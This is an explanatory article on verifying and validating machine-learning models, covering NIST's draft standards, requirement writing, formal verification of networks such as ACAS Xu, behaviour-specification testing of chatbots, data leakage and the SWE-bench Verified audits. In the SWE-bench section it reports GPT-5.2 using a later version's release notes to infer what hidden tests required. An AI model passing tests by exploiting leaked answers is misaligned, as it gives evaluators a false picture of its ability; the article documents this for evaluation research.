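# Verification and validation of machine-learning models before deployment

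## What verification and validation mean for a learned model

Developers use verification and validation to decide whether a machine-learning model is ready for release. A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Chatbots, driving software and programs that read medical scans all contain one. Verification means checking that the model meets its written requirements. Validation means checking that it serves its intended purpose in the conditions where people will use it. Both terms come from older engineering practice. *AI Red Teaming*, a post by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, dates their use on software back more than four decades.

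Suppose a supermarket chain orders a model that names fruit and vegetables from pictures taken by a camera above the self-checkout scale, so that shoppers need not search a menu. The contract requires the model to answer within half a second and to name the right item in at least 98 per cent of the pictures in an agreed collection. The developer verifies the model by testing it against these requirements, and it scores 98.5 per cent at a third of a second. The model then fails validation when the chain installs it in a shop, where it gets about 15 items in 100 wrong because most shoppers weigh their fruit in thin plastic bags, and the agreed collection contained hardly any bags.

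Conversely, a version that takes 0.6 seconds fails verification because it breaks the contract, though no shopper would notice the difference. In both cases the requirements are at fault. Verification checks a model against its written requirements, so only validation can reveal mistakes in them.

The formal definitions are similar. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, takes them from ISO 9000, an international standard on quality management. In NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a standard on testing AI, verification means checking whether a product meets the specifications it is being built to, and validation means checking whether it meets the requirements of a particular intended use. NIST adds that a developer can verify a model using only the specification, whereas validation requires knowledge of the user, the task and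 the setting. Often the people who need that knowledge don't have it. The company that builds a large model understands how it works but may not know what its customers' customers do with it, while the final user knows the task but cannot look inside the model.

In defence and other safety-critical work, validation also includes a limit on risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) defines it as confirming that a system fulfils its purpose in its operational environment "without causing unacceptable risk", so a useful model can still fail validation.

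Validation is relative to a model's operating conditions, meaning the users, inputs, places and circumstances for which its makers intend it. For a model used at a shop till, these include the bags, the shop lighting and shoppers in a hurry, so a model that works well at one chain's tills may be useless at a market stall.

### The other meaning of "validation"

Machine-learning practitioners use "validation" in a different sense. They usually divide their examples into a training set, a validation set and a test set. The model learns from the training set. The developers then try different settings, such as model size or training length, and compare the resulting versions on the validation set. They do not use the test set until they have picked a version. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (2024) records this usage, in which "model validation" assesses a trained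 model on a validation dataset and "model testing" then examines how well it performs on a separate set of examples.

A good score on a validation set does not validate a model in the engineering sense. The examples usually come out of the same collection as the training examples, so if the collection lacks bags, the validation set lacks them too. The score also flatters the winner. Say that 20 versions of the fruit model are equally good, each right on 95 per cent of pictures in the long run, and that the developers compare them on 500 pictures. Luck alone spreads the scores, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. If the versions err independently, the best of the 20 will typically score close to 97 per cent, and it is no better than the other 19. (Real versions tend to trip over the same pictures, which makes the effect smaller.)

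This is why developers need held-out data, examples they keep out of training and use only for testing. A validation set does not qualify because they have already used it for tuning.

NIST discusses a similar double meaning in the phrase "test data" and considers it harmless as long as readers can tell the two uses apart. The double meaning of "validation" is riskier, because a buyer who reads "validation accuracy: 97 per cent" on a data sheet can easily mistake a score from tuning the model for evidence about its performance in real use.

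### Why a learned model is harder to check than ordinary software

The tax rules specify what a payroll program should pay each employee, so a tester can work out the right answer by hand and compare it with the program's output. Nobody can write such a specification for telling a nectarine from a peach in a photograph. Instead, developers collect pictures, people label them, and the labelled pictures serve as the specification. Much of the requirement is therefore implicit in the data, and a gap in the data leaves the requirement incomplete.

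Testable criteria are harder to write for more ambitious tasks. Naming a fruit has a right answer, but there are many ways to help a customer with a complaint, and people disagree about which are good. NIST acknowledges that evaluators cannot turn some objectives into testable criteria. For these, it suggests measuring the vaguer objective directly, for instance by surveying users about whether they are satisfied, and accepting less precision.

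Results for a learned model are also statistical. When a payroll program underpays someone, a programmer can find and fix the faulty line of code, but a fruit model that is wrong on 3 pictures in 200 has no such line. Its developers can report a failure rate, which is the share of uses in which the model fails in a stated way. Developers usually report failures per mile for a driving system, and might report failures per visit for a medical model.

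A failure rate belongs to a model and a mix of inputs together. Suppose the fruit model gets 1 per cent of loose fruit wrong and 25 per cent of bagged fruit. In the agreed collection 2 per cent of the pictures show bags, so the overall failure rate is

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 25% ≈ 1.5%,

which satisfies the contract. In the shop 60 per cent of the fruit comes in bags, and the rate is

0.40 × 1% + 0.60 × 25% = 15.4%.

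The model is identical in both places, and only the mix of inputs has changed. Statisticians use the term distribution shift for a difference between the inputs in training or testing and the inputs in use. It can also happen after release. When a chain swaps plastic bags for paper ones, the inputs change, and earlier test results no longer show how well the model works at the till. NIST calls evaluation results "time-bound" for this reason, and adds that some AI systems also keep changing as they learn.

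Testers also cannot try every input. A small greyscale picture of 200 by 200 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, allows 256^40,000 different images, a number with more than 96,000 digits. Ordinary software also has too many inputs to try, but a tester can read the code, see that it treats all salaries between two tax thresholds alike, and check a couple of them plus the thresholds. Testers can't group a trained model's inputs this way, because the model consists of millions or billions of numbers, and two pictures that look the same to a person can produce different answers. A mathematical proof would cover every input, but in NIST's judgement "formal verification of large models is not generally achievable".

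Engineers normally test the parts of a complicated product separately and then test how they fit together. This works less well when one of the parts is a learned model, because its behaviour and its effects on everything connected to it, including people, are hard to predict. Testing the model alone can also be too narrow. NIST gives the example of an organisation that wants to know whether its AI system is secure but examines only the model. The findings don't establish whether the system is secure because they leave out the infrastructure around the model.

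People in the field disagree about how far this calls for new methods. CISA holds that AI testing must fit within established software practice, and warns experts against recreating methods that already exist. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies support, argued by contrast in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) that advanced general-purpose systems raise their own challenges and need separate, detailed guidance. (TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation.) *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025), a research survey, gives the Forum some support, since the TEVV tradition depends on an understanding of the system that evaluators of general-purpose AI often lack.

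The two positions conflict less than they seem to. CISA's claim is about strategy and operations, and CISA acknowledges that the specific tools differ. Testers can write down objectives, set the pass mark before the test and keep records for a learned model just as they do for payroll software. But they cannot assume, as they can with payroll software, that a few good results extend to every similar case, because nobody can be sure which cases the model treats as similar.

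### Kinds of test, from stored examples to real use

Developers usually take a model through several kinds of test, each closer to real use than the last. Each stage needs an acceptance criterion, which is a result the model must reach before it moves on. Developers should set the criterion in advance, because a team that has already seen a score of 94 per cent may find reasons to accept it. The supermarket did set its criterion in advance, but it used one pass mark for all pictures together, so good results on loose fruit hid poor results on bagged fruit. A separate limit for bagged fruit would have stopped the model at the first stage, provided the collection held enough pictures of bags to measure those results.

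| Kind of test | Are the inputs real? | Are the surroundings real? | Are the consequences real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data: the model answers stored examples | Usually, but old and selected | No | No |
| Simulation: the model acts in an artificial environment | Mostly not; software generates them, sometimes from recordings | Imitated, but they react to the model | No |
| Replay test: developers feed recorded real inputs to the new model | Yes, recorded | Recorded, so they cannot react | No |
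| Silent trial: the model runs on live inputs and nobody sees or acts on its answers | Yes, live | Yes, except that nobody responds to the model | No |
| Pilot: real use on a small scale, with monitoring and a rule for stopping | Yes, live | Yes, for a few sites or users | Yes, on a small scale |
| Full release | Yes, live | Yes | Yes, at full scale |

The order is rough. Stored photographs are often more realistic inputs than anything a simulator produces, but simulation ranks higher because its surroundings respond to what the model does. If a simulated car brakes late, it gets closer to the car in front, whereas the next stored photograph is the same whatever the model answered. A replay test uses inputs that real users produced, but as with stored photographs, those inputs don't change in response to the model.

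Replaying one week of camera images from the till would have easily revealed the problem with the bags. A silent trial, in which the model runs while shoppers keep using the menu, could also reveal faults that recordings do not contain, such as slow answers when every till is busy. Only a pilot would show how shoppers respond to the model's answers. Some would accept a wrong name without looking, and a few might discover that the model mistakes avocados for onions and exploit the error to pay less.

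NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme, which launched with three tests and results from a single model, uses held-out data that the models have not seen before. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, this should make the results more objective than those of public benchmarks, which are standard tests that anyone can download and so can train on.

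Another NIST programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), comes closer to testing real use. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes its three levels. Model testing checks whether a system performs as advertised. In red-teaming, people try to attack or misuse it. In field testing, people use it in realistic scenarios. NIST involves people because they can reveal previously unknown effects, good and bad. In the table, field testing would fall somewhere between a simulation and a pilot, because real users ask their own questions but in a staged setting where a bad answer has no consequences for them.

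Full release belongs in the table because it also produces evidence. NIST's (2026) report on monitoring deployed AI systems lists the first purpose of monitoring as "to validate that an AI system is operating reliably and as expected", followed by tracking unforeseen outputs. Validation in this sense starts before release and continues after it.

### NIST's outline and its draft framework

NIST has not yet finished a standard for this work, but it has two documents under way. The older, the July 2025 outline, is a step towards a "zero draft", NIST's term for a thorough preliminary text that it gives to a standards body to complete.

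The outline treats evaluation as the broadest term, meaning the use of a documented method to determine how far something meets a set of criteria. Verification and validation are evaluations with different goals. Testing is one of many evaluation methods, a strictly specified and repeatable procedure for measuring a defined characteristic. The same test can therefore serve verification or validation, and part of a validation may consist only of interviews with users, without any tests.

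NIST plans five clauses for the standard, on scope, references, terminology, concepts and governance, with appendices for worked examples and a catalogue of methods. The standard will prescribe no particular tests, because NIST thinks the field is moving too fast for that. Instead, the written report should explain what the evaluators could and could not measure, how uncertain the results are, and how their applicability may change with time. NIST intends to submit the finished draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in the AI work of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. After that, NIST will have no more influence over the text than any other contributor.

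The newer document, NIST AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes a method that an organisation can use to design its own assessment. NIST announced the draft on 7 August 2026. The resulting assessment is called a "TEVV-Athlon". The organisation tests an AI system through a set of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks". These Blocks relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

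The method has four stages, as the risk consultant Larry Marks sets out in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (2026):

1. Articulate and organize: the organisation states its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them.
2. Define and construct: it decides what to measure and how.
3. Apply and measure: it runs the assessment.
4. Synthesize and interrogate: it interprets the results for the decision at hand.

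The sequence would have helped the supermarket, whose contract should have started from the till rather than a collection of pictures. Marks also reports that the draft warns of Goodhart's Law, which says that a measure can stop being a good measure once people make it their target. A developer who tunes a model until it does well on one benchmark may learn little about how it will do in practice, so NIST recommends several complementary kinds of evaluation, including real-world testing.

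Neither document was final in early December 2026. NIST's project page, last updated on 30 July, listed the testing standard as a "draft outline". The first zero draft to appear dealt with documentation, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) reported on 31 July. The comment period for NIST AI 200-2 ran until 6 October. On 4 December, NIST's overview page, *SI measurement and evaluation*, listed no finished version of either document (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term NIST now uses there for AI). The definitions may still change, because NIST listed them first among the points on which it asked for comments in August.

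## Checking a model against written requirements

A testable requirement states the conditions under which it applies, a measure, and a threshold that the measure must reach. A developer can't verify a model against an aim such as "detects pedestrians reliably" because it doesn't specify which pedestrians, at what distance, in what light, or how many misses still count as reliable.

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, worked through this for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system for cars that runs only in a simulator. They started from the requirement that SMIRK should brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. It can fail by missing a pedestrian, who may die if the driver doesn't brake either, or by braking hard for something like a traffic cone, which the driver can do almost nothing about. The team therefore wrote requirements for both hazards.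 Those in the table apply to pedestrians on or near the road, once the radar reports an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds.

| Aim | Conditions | Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise pedestrians | Within 80 m | Accuracy | 93% |
| Miss few of them | Within 50 m | Share missed | At most 7% |
| Avoid false alarms | Within 80 m | False detections per image | At most 0.1% |
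| Avoid repeated misses | Within 80 m, five images in a row at ten per second | Share of sequences with more than one miss | At most 1% |
| Locate pedestrians | Within 80 m | Error in position | At most 50 cm |

The distances follow from the operating conditions, which limit the car to 70 km/h, or 19.4 metres per second. A car four seconds from a standing pedestrian is therefore at most 78 metres away. The conditions also restrict the car to a country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The 93 per cent figure came from an example in AMLAS, a published method for arguing that a learned component is safe. Borg and colleagues then checked the figure for SMIRK in a feasibility analysis and in system tests. Borrowed thresholds need such a check because a miss rate that is tolerable at 70 km/h may not be tolerable at 120 km/h.

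A single missed image hardly matters because it loses only a tenth of a second, but the limit on repeated misses is stricter than it looks. A model that missed 7 per cent of images, independently of each other, would miss two or more in about 4 per cent of five-image sequences, which is four times the limit. To pass, it would have to reduce its miss rate to about 3 per cent.

According to *Verification of the learned model*, a University of York guide by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, turning requirements into tests takes both people who know the application, to spell out what the requirements leave implicit, and people who know the technology, to add tests for the typical weaknesses of learned models. The guide also recommends varying conditions that matter in use, which for a self-driving car means the weather rather than the contrast of the image.

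### Tests built from requirements

The simplest test is to run the model on held-out data and compare the result with the threshold. SMIRK's requirements also cover pedestrians of every size, appearance and upright pose, so testers need separate results for each group. Dividing the data this way quickly makes the groups small. Suppose the held-out data contain 40 children and the model misses three. The miss rate is 7.5 per cent, slightly over the limit, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 20 per cent. The true rate could be on either side of the limit, and testers can only find out which by using more pictures of children.

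Some groups may be missing from the data. Borg and colleagues took SMIRK's pedestrians from the simulator's catalogue, which offered men and women in casual or business clothes, boys, and male road workers. Because the catalogue had no girls, breaking down the results by type of pedestrian cannot show how SMIRK performs on them.

A small behavioural test checks one ability with a few purpose-made inputs, as a programmer tests a single function. One such test for a pedestrian detector might show people standing still on the road, a situation that Borg and colleagues describe as difficult for some systems. Another might show traffic cones, with "no pedestrian" as the expected answer. When a model fails one of these tests, its developers know where to look, which they don't when an overall score drops by a point. But a dozen pictures are too few to estimate a failure rate well, and the tests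 cover only situations that the testers think of.

All these tests depend on somebody knowing the right answer. Metamorphic tests do not. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks that the output changes as it should. For a model f, a change T to the input and its expected effect S on the output, the test is whether

f(T(x)) = S(f(x)).

If the tester mirrors a street scene, the box the model draws around a pedestrian should move to the mirrored position. If the tester adds light fog, the box should stay where it is. These checks don't need labeled pictures, so testers can use as many pictures as they can collect.

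A model that is consistently wrong passes these checks. A detector that never finds anyone satisfies both rules, because it finds no one in either the original image or the altered one. The rules can also be wrong. A mirrored "turn left" sign is a "turn right" sign, and thick enough fog hides a pedestrian from anybody.

### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a model's output meets a condition for every input in a region. The region and the condition together are called the property. For instance, the region may contain all pictures that differ from a given photograph by at most one brightness step in each pixel, and the condition may be that the label stays the same. There are too many such pictures to test one by one, so the verifier, the program that looks for the proof, calculates with ranges of values.

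A network with one input shows how this works. Many networks use a function called relu, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Take

y = relu(2x − 1) − relu(x − 0.5), for x between 0.9 and 1.1.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, follows the smallest and largest possible values through the network:

- 2x − 1 lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and relu changes nothing because these numbers are positive.
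- x − 0.5 lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and again relu changes nothing.
- y therefore lies between 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8.

The true range is narrower. Since relu changes nothing here, y = (2x − 1) − (x − 0.5) = x − 0.5, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The computed bound is sound, meaning no output falls outside it, but it is three times too wide. To reach 0.2, x would have to be 0.9 in one term and 1.1 in the other.

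If a requirement is that y must be at least 0.1, interval arithmetic proves that the model meets it. If the minimum is 0.3, the model still meets the requirement, but interval arithmetic can't confirm it. If the requirement is instead that y must be at most 0.5, one counterexample is enough to show that the model violates it, such as x = 1.05, which gives y = 0.55.

The bounds get looser with depth, because each layer starts from the inflated range of the layer before. Suppose a second layer computes z = relu(2y) − relu(y). For positive y, this equals y, so the true range of z is still 0.4 to 0.6. Interval arithmetic starts with a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for y and gives a range of −0.4 to 1.4 for z, which is nine times too wide.

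One remedy is to split the region. For x between 0.9 and 1.0, interval arithmetic puts y between 0.3 and 0.6, and for x between 1.0 and 1.1 it puts y between 0.4 and 0.7. Together these bounds prove that y is at least 0.3, which the single pass could not prove. Another is to carry a formula in x instead of a pair of numbers, so that the two terms can partly cancel, which gives the exact answer in this example.

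Verification gets harder when the input to a ReLU can be either negative or positive within the region. The verifier must then either enclose the ReLU between straight lines, which loses precision, or treat the two cases separately, which produces up to 2^n combinations for n such ReLUs. The best current verifiers enclose first and split into cases only where the resulting bounds are too loose.

### The aircraft networks that became the standard test

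ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had computed the best advice for each situation in advance, but the resulting table took up more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about storing it on certified aircraft hardware. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that needed less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and uses the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds to score five pieces of advice: no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

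Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that this could not rule out faulty advice in situations between the simulated cases. They built a verifier and wrote ten properties for it to check. One was that the network advises a strong right turn if an intruder is near and approaching from the left. The verifier proved this in a little over five hours for the one network the property covered. Another was that the score for "no turn needed", where lower is better, stays below a set limit when the intruder is distant and much slower. The verifier proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours of computing and ran out of time on the other four.

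It also found a fault in one network. When the two aircraft were far apart in height and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network was supposed to repeat that advice or withdraw it. For some inputs it did neither, which disagreed with the original table. Signs of the discrepancy had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Verifying these networks is now routine. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results on 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Three tools settled all of them, proving that the property held in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, took about two seconds for many of the proofs.

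### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The same competition gives a picture of how far the methods reach.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to anything from one pixel to the whole picture | α,β-CROWN proved 18 of 18 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives changes of up to 1/255 in every pixel value | α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200, a tool called ACT all 200 |
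| Six image classifiers trained to make proofs easier | Not stated | The label survives changes of 1/255 to 8/255 | α,β-CROWN settled 38 of 60 |
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence stay in its class | Two tools settled all 1,080, with 662 violations |

Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is nearly 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, yet the winner proved every property of the larger network and only three-fifths of those of the smaller ones. Transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, contain operations that are harder to enclose than a relu. ACT's perfect score deserves some caution because that benchmark's designers had removed most pictures with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly reported a proof would seldom be caught. ACT also drew ten penalties on other networks.

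Most of these properties also cover only tiny changes to one picture, so a proof gives a developer no information about the next picture. The two vision transformers label only about 60 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly.

Some properties are broader. A monotonicity property requires the output to move in a fixed direction as an input rises, which makes it the formal counterpart of a metamorphic test. Ladner and colleagues include one for networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50 properties in a new set of monotonicity properties for the ACAS Xu networks.

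Verifiers are programs and can be wrong. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect answer and awards 10 for a correct one, yet eight of the thirteen tools incurred penalties. The winner incurred one penalty, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, incurred none, although its developers had used Anthropic's Claude to write it over two months. Rounding is a known source of error. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and a verifier that treats the arithmetic as exact may certify a network that breaks the property when it runs. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed how to search for inputs that violate robustness properties that a verifier has certified.

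For language models the results are more tentative. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tried to show that GPT-2 keeps predicting the same next token (a word or part of one) when the numbers that encode its prompt change slightly. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The method relies on a safety multiplier that the researchers chose by experiment. With a multiplier of 2.0, 150 checks on GPT-2 found no false guarantees, but raising the multiplier from 1.5 to 2.0 cut the main success rate from 54 to 40 per cent. Because the guarantees depend on a multiplier chosen by experiment, they are useful evidence about GPT-2 but not proof.

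### Behaviour specifications for language models

Several developers publish documents that describe how their language models should behave. One rule might be that the model never denies being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. To test this rule, an evaluator has to specify the conditions, a measure and a threshold, as for a pedestrian detector. The conditions have to distinguish sincere questions from questions asked during role-play in which the user has asked the model to act as a human character. The measure could be the share of answers that break the rule, and the threshold could be a maximum of 5 in 1,000.

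Writing and marking thousands of such tests by hand is slow, so evaluators increasingly use models for both. In *SpecEval* (2025), one model writes test prompts for each statement in a specification, the model under test answers them, and another model judges whether each answer complies. The judge returns a true-or-false verdict, an explanation and a confidence score. The study tested 16 models from six developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

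A model that passes has behaved well on a sample of prompts. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10^94 different prompts of 20 tokens, and current models accept far longer ones. A proof would have to cover all the relevant prompts together. Formal verification lacks the computing power for this, and no formula picks out every prompt in which someone sincerely asks or every answer that amounts to a denial.

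The sentence classifiers in the verification competition show how much of a written requirement can get lost in an attempt to verify it. Their task includes recognising when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. The benchmark's designers turned each sentence and its rewordings into points in a 30-dimensional space and drew a box around them. The verifier then checked every point in the box. But many of those points may not correspond to any sentence, and the box may leave out rewordings that the designers did not think of. A proof would also cover only the classifier, which is a small filter in front of the chatbot, and not the chatbot itself.

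GPT-4.1 wrote the prompts for SpecEval, so they may miss situations that GPT-4.1 would not generate. The study also had each model choose its most likely next token at every step. Deployed chatbots often choose with some randomness, so they can give answers that the test never recorded.

Judges make mistakes too, and their mistakes matter most when violations are rare. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5 of 1,000 answers, and the judge catches all five but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the compliant answers. The judge will report about 25 violations, of which about 20 are false. A developer who allows up to 5 violations per 1,000 answers would then reject a model that meets the requirement. A lenient judge causes the more dangerous error of accepting a model that fails it.

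SpecEval mostly reports average adherence over all prompts. If a specification has 100 statements with equal numbers of prompts, a model can score 95 per cent while violating five statements every time, so each statement needs its own acceptance criterion.

### When the requirement is wrong or incomplete

A proof can show that a model meets a requirement, but the requirement itself may be wrong. One of the ten ACAS Xu properties was mistaken. It held that "no turn needed" should never be the worst-rated advice when the intruder is distant and much slower. The verifier found violations in 35 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so an aircraft that is already turning may continue to turn even when the intruder is far away. Ladner and colleagues still use the property, so some of the 47 violations in their competition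 may not be faults.

An incomplete requirement is more dangerous because nothing draws attention to it. The ten properties concern single pieces of advice, but ACAS Xu is meant to avoid collisions, which depends on a series of decisions and on how the aircraft moves. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the networks and the aircraft together. They generously assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, and an intruder that flies in a straight line. Their program worked backwards from near-collisions, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally, to check whether a normal encounter could lead to one.

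Bak and Tran's method usually found an encounter that ended in a near-collision in under a minute. In one case, a faster intruder approached from behind, and the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system advised a turn that brought it back in. None of the ten properties rules out such advice. Random simulation would have struggled to find some of the dangerous cases. When the aircraft started at different heights, it produced an average of only 0.07 near-collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters.

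They did prove safety for a limited version of the problem, in which aircraft fly at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and a modified system rounds its inputs before passing them to the networks. That result is closer to what an operator cares about than any property of a single network, but it still depends on the intruder flying straight.

SMIRK has a similar gap, which its developers knowingly left open. Its requirements cover only upright pedestrians, so a model could meet all of them and still not brake for a person who has fallen on the road. That would not be a failure under any test derived from the requirements.

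## Testing on data from other places and later times

Held-out data can reveal failures that no written requirement covers, because the data include whatever turned up during collection. A model's score on held-out data estimates how often it will be right on new inputs that arrive the same way the test examples did.

Suppose a model that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays is right about 1,840 of 2,000 held-out images, or 92 per cent. The standard error is

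√(0.92 × 0.08 / 2,000) ≈ 0.6 percentage points,

so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 90.8 to 93.2 per cent. That interval allows only for luck in which images landed in the test set, and it assumes that the images are independent of one another. If they show 200 patients ten times each, and the model tends to be right or wrong about a whole patient, the test has closer to 200 independent examples and the standard error is about 1.9 points. The interval also assumes that future images will resemble the test images, so a new X-ray machine could put the true accuracy well outside it, and testing on more of the old images won't help.

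### How a held-out score becomes too high

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the right answer that comes from how the data was collected, sampled or prepared. The relationship doesn't exist in real use, so leakage usually makes the model's test score too high.

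Duplicates are the simplest case. Suppose a fifth of the test images also appear in the training set, and the model gets all of those right but only 80% of the others. Its score is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 80% = 84%, four points too high. Removing exact copies may not be enough. Kapoor and Narayanan cite research on predicting gene mutations from tissue images, where the training and test sets contained images from the same patients. A model can do well on such a test by learning features peculiar to those patients, which don't help with new ones. Putting all of a patient's images on the same side of the split prevents this.

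Information from the future also leaks into the training data if developers shuffle five years of records before splitting them into training and test sets. The model then learns from some of this year's cases and is tested on cases from three years ago. A single column of data can have the same effect. The inputs to one model for predicting high blood pressure included whether the patient took drugs for the condition, which doctors prescribe only after diagnosing it.

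Leakage through data preparation is harder to spot. Suppose researchers measure 10,000 genes in 100 people and toss a coin to label each person ill or healthy. The labels are random, so a fair test would give about 50 per cent accuracy. But with so many genes, some will match the labels fairly well by chance. If the researchers pick the best 20 genes using all 100 people before setting some aside for testing, the chosen genes will already fit the test group, and the score will be well above 50 per cent. Filling in missing values from the full dataset can leak information in a similar way. Developers should split the data before they do anything else.

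Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews in which researchers had criticised work in their own discipline, and found 294 papers with leakage across 17 fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by its latest update, in May 2024. It draws on 41 reviews, 20 of which also give the number of papers they covered. Those 20 reviews identified problems in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55 per cent. One review of legal research supplied 156 of the 560, and without it the share is 48 per cent.

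Neither percentage is a reliable estimate for machine-learning research in general. Reviewers may choose fields where they already suspect trouble, which would make the percentages too high, but most of them read only the papers, not the code, which would make them too low. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan say the total is probably "a vast underestimate".

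Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed four papers on predicting civil wars, all of which had reported that complex models beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Three had filled in missing values using training and test data together, or reused a dataset prepared that way. The fourth used inputs that stood in for the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected these errors, the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression. Nobody could have found the errors by reading the papers alone.

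### SWE-bench Verified

For language models, the main form of leakage is contamination, where test questions or their answers appear in the training data. Contamination is hard to avoid because developers train these models on enormous collections of public text and code.

SWE-bench, a test of programming ability from 2023, consists of real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the project's code as it stood before the fix, and must write a change. It passes if hidden tests confirm that the change fixes the problem and that everything else still works. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on this smaller set became standard in announcements of new models.

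OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these problems. Some tests required a detail missing from the problem description, such as a function with the exact name "get_annotation". Others checked features that the description did not mention, as in one problem that described a single bug but had tests covering three.

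That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. A model that worked only from the reports should therefore have been unlikely to score much above 84 per cent. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it used the release notes of a later version of the software to work out the parameter that the hidden tests required.

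OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the task for some problems. OpenAI published examples rather than a contamination rate, so the evidence shows that contamination occurred but not how many points it added to any model's score.

The audit focused on tests that reject good code, but a test can also accept code that nobody would want. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 changes written by five AI models for three of the benchmark's projects. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had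 accepted years before, and approved only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 per cent approval scored 50.

After this adjustment, approval was still about 24 points below the automatic score, and METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Poor style was one reason, but some changes broke other code or did not fix the problem. The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because a human programmer could normally revise the work after a first review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may have changed since.

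METR assumed that maintainers would also reject every change that failed the tests. It checked changes for 27 problems and found only one where a good fix had failed the tests. With so small a sample, the true share of such problems could be as high as 19 per cent, so this is weak evidence against OpenAI's finding that many tests are too strict.

OpenAI had recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Both benchmarks have these faults because programmers wrote the tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and never meant them to judge every possible solution.

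### Keeping the test data secret

An independent body can prevent contamination by keeping the test data private. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE), which began in July 2026, works this way. Organisations submit an unpublished dataset and a task, and developers submit models. According to its road map (NIST, 2026), NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests, including some on sensitive government data that it could never release.

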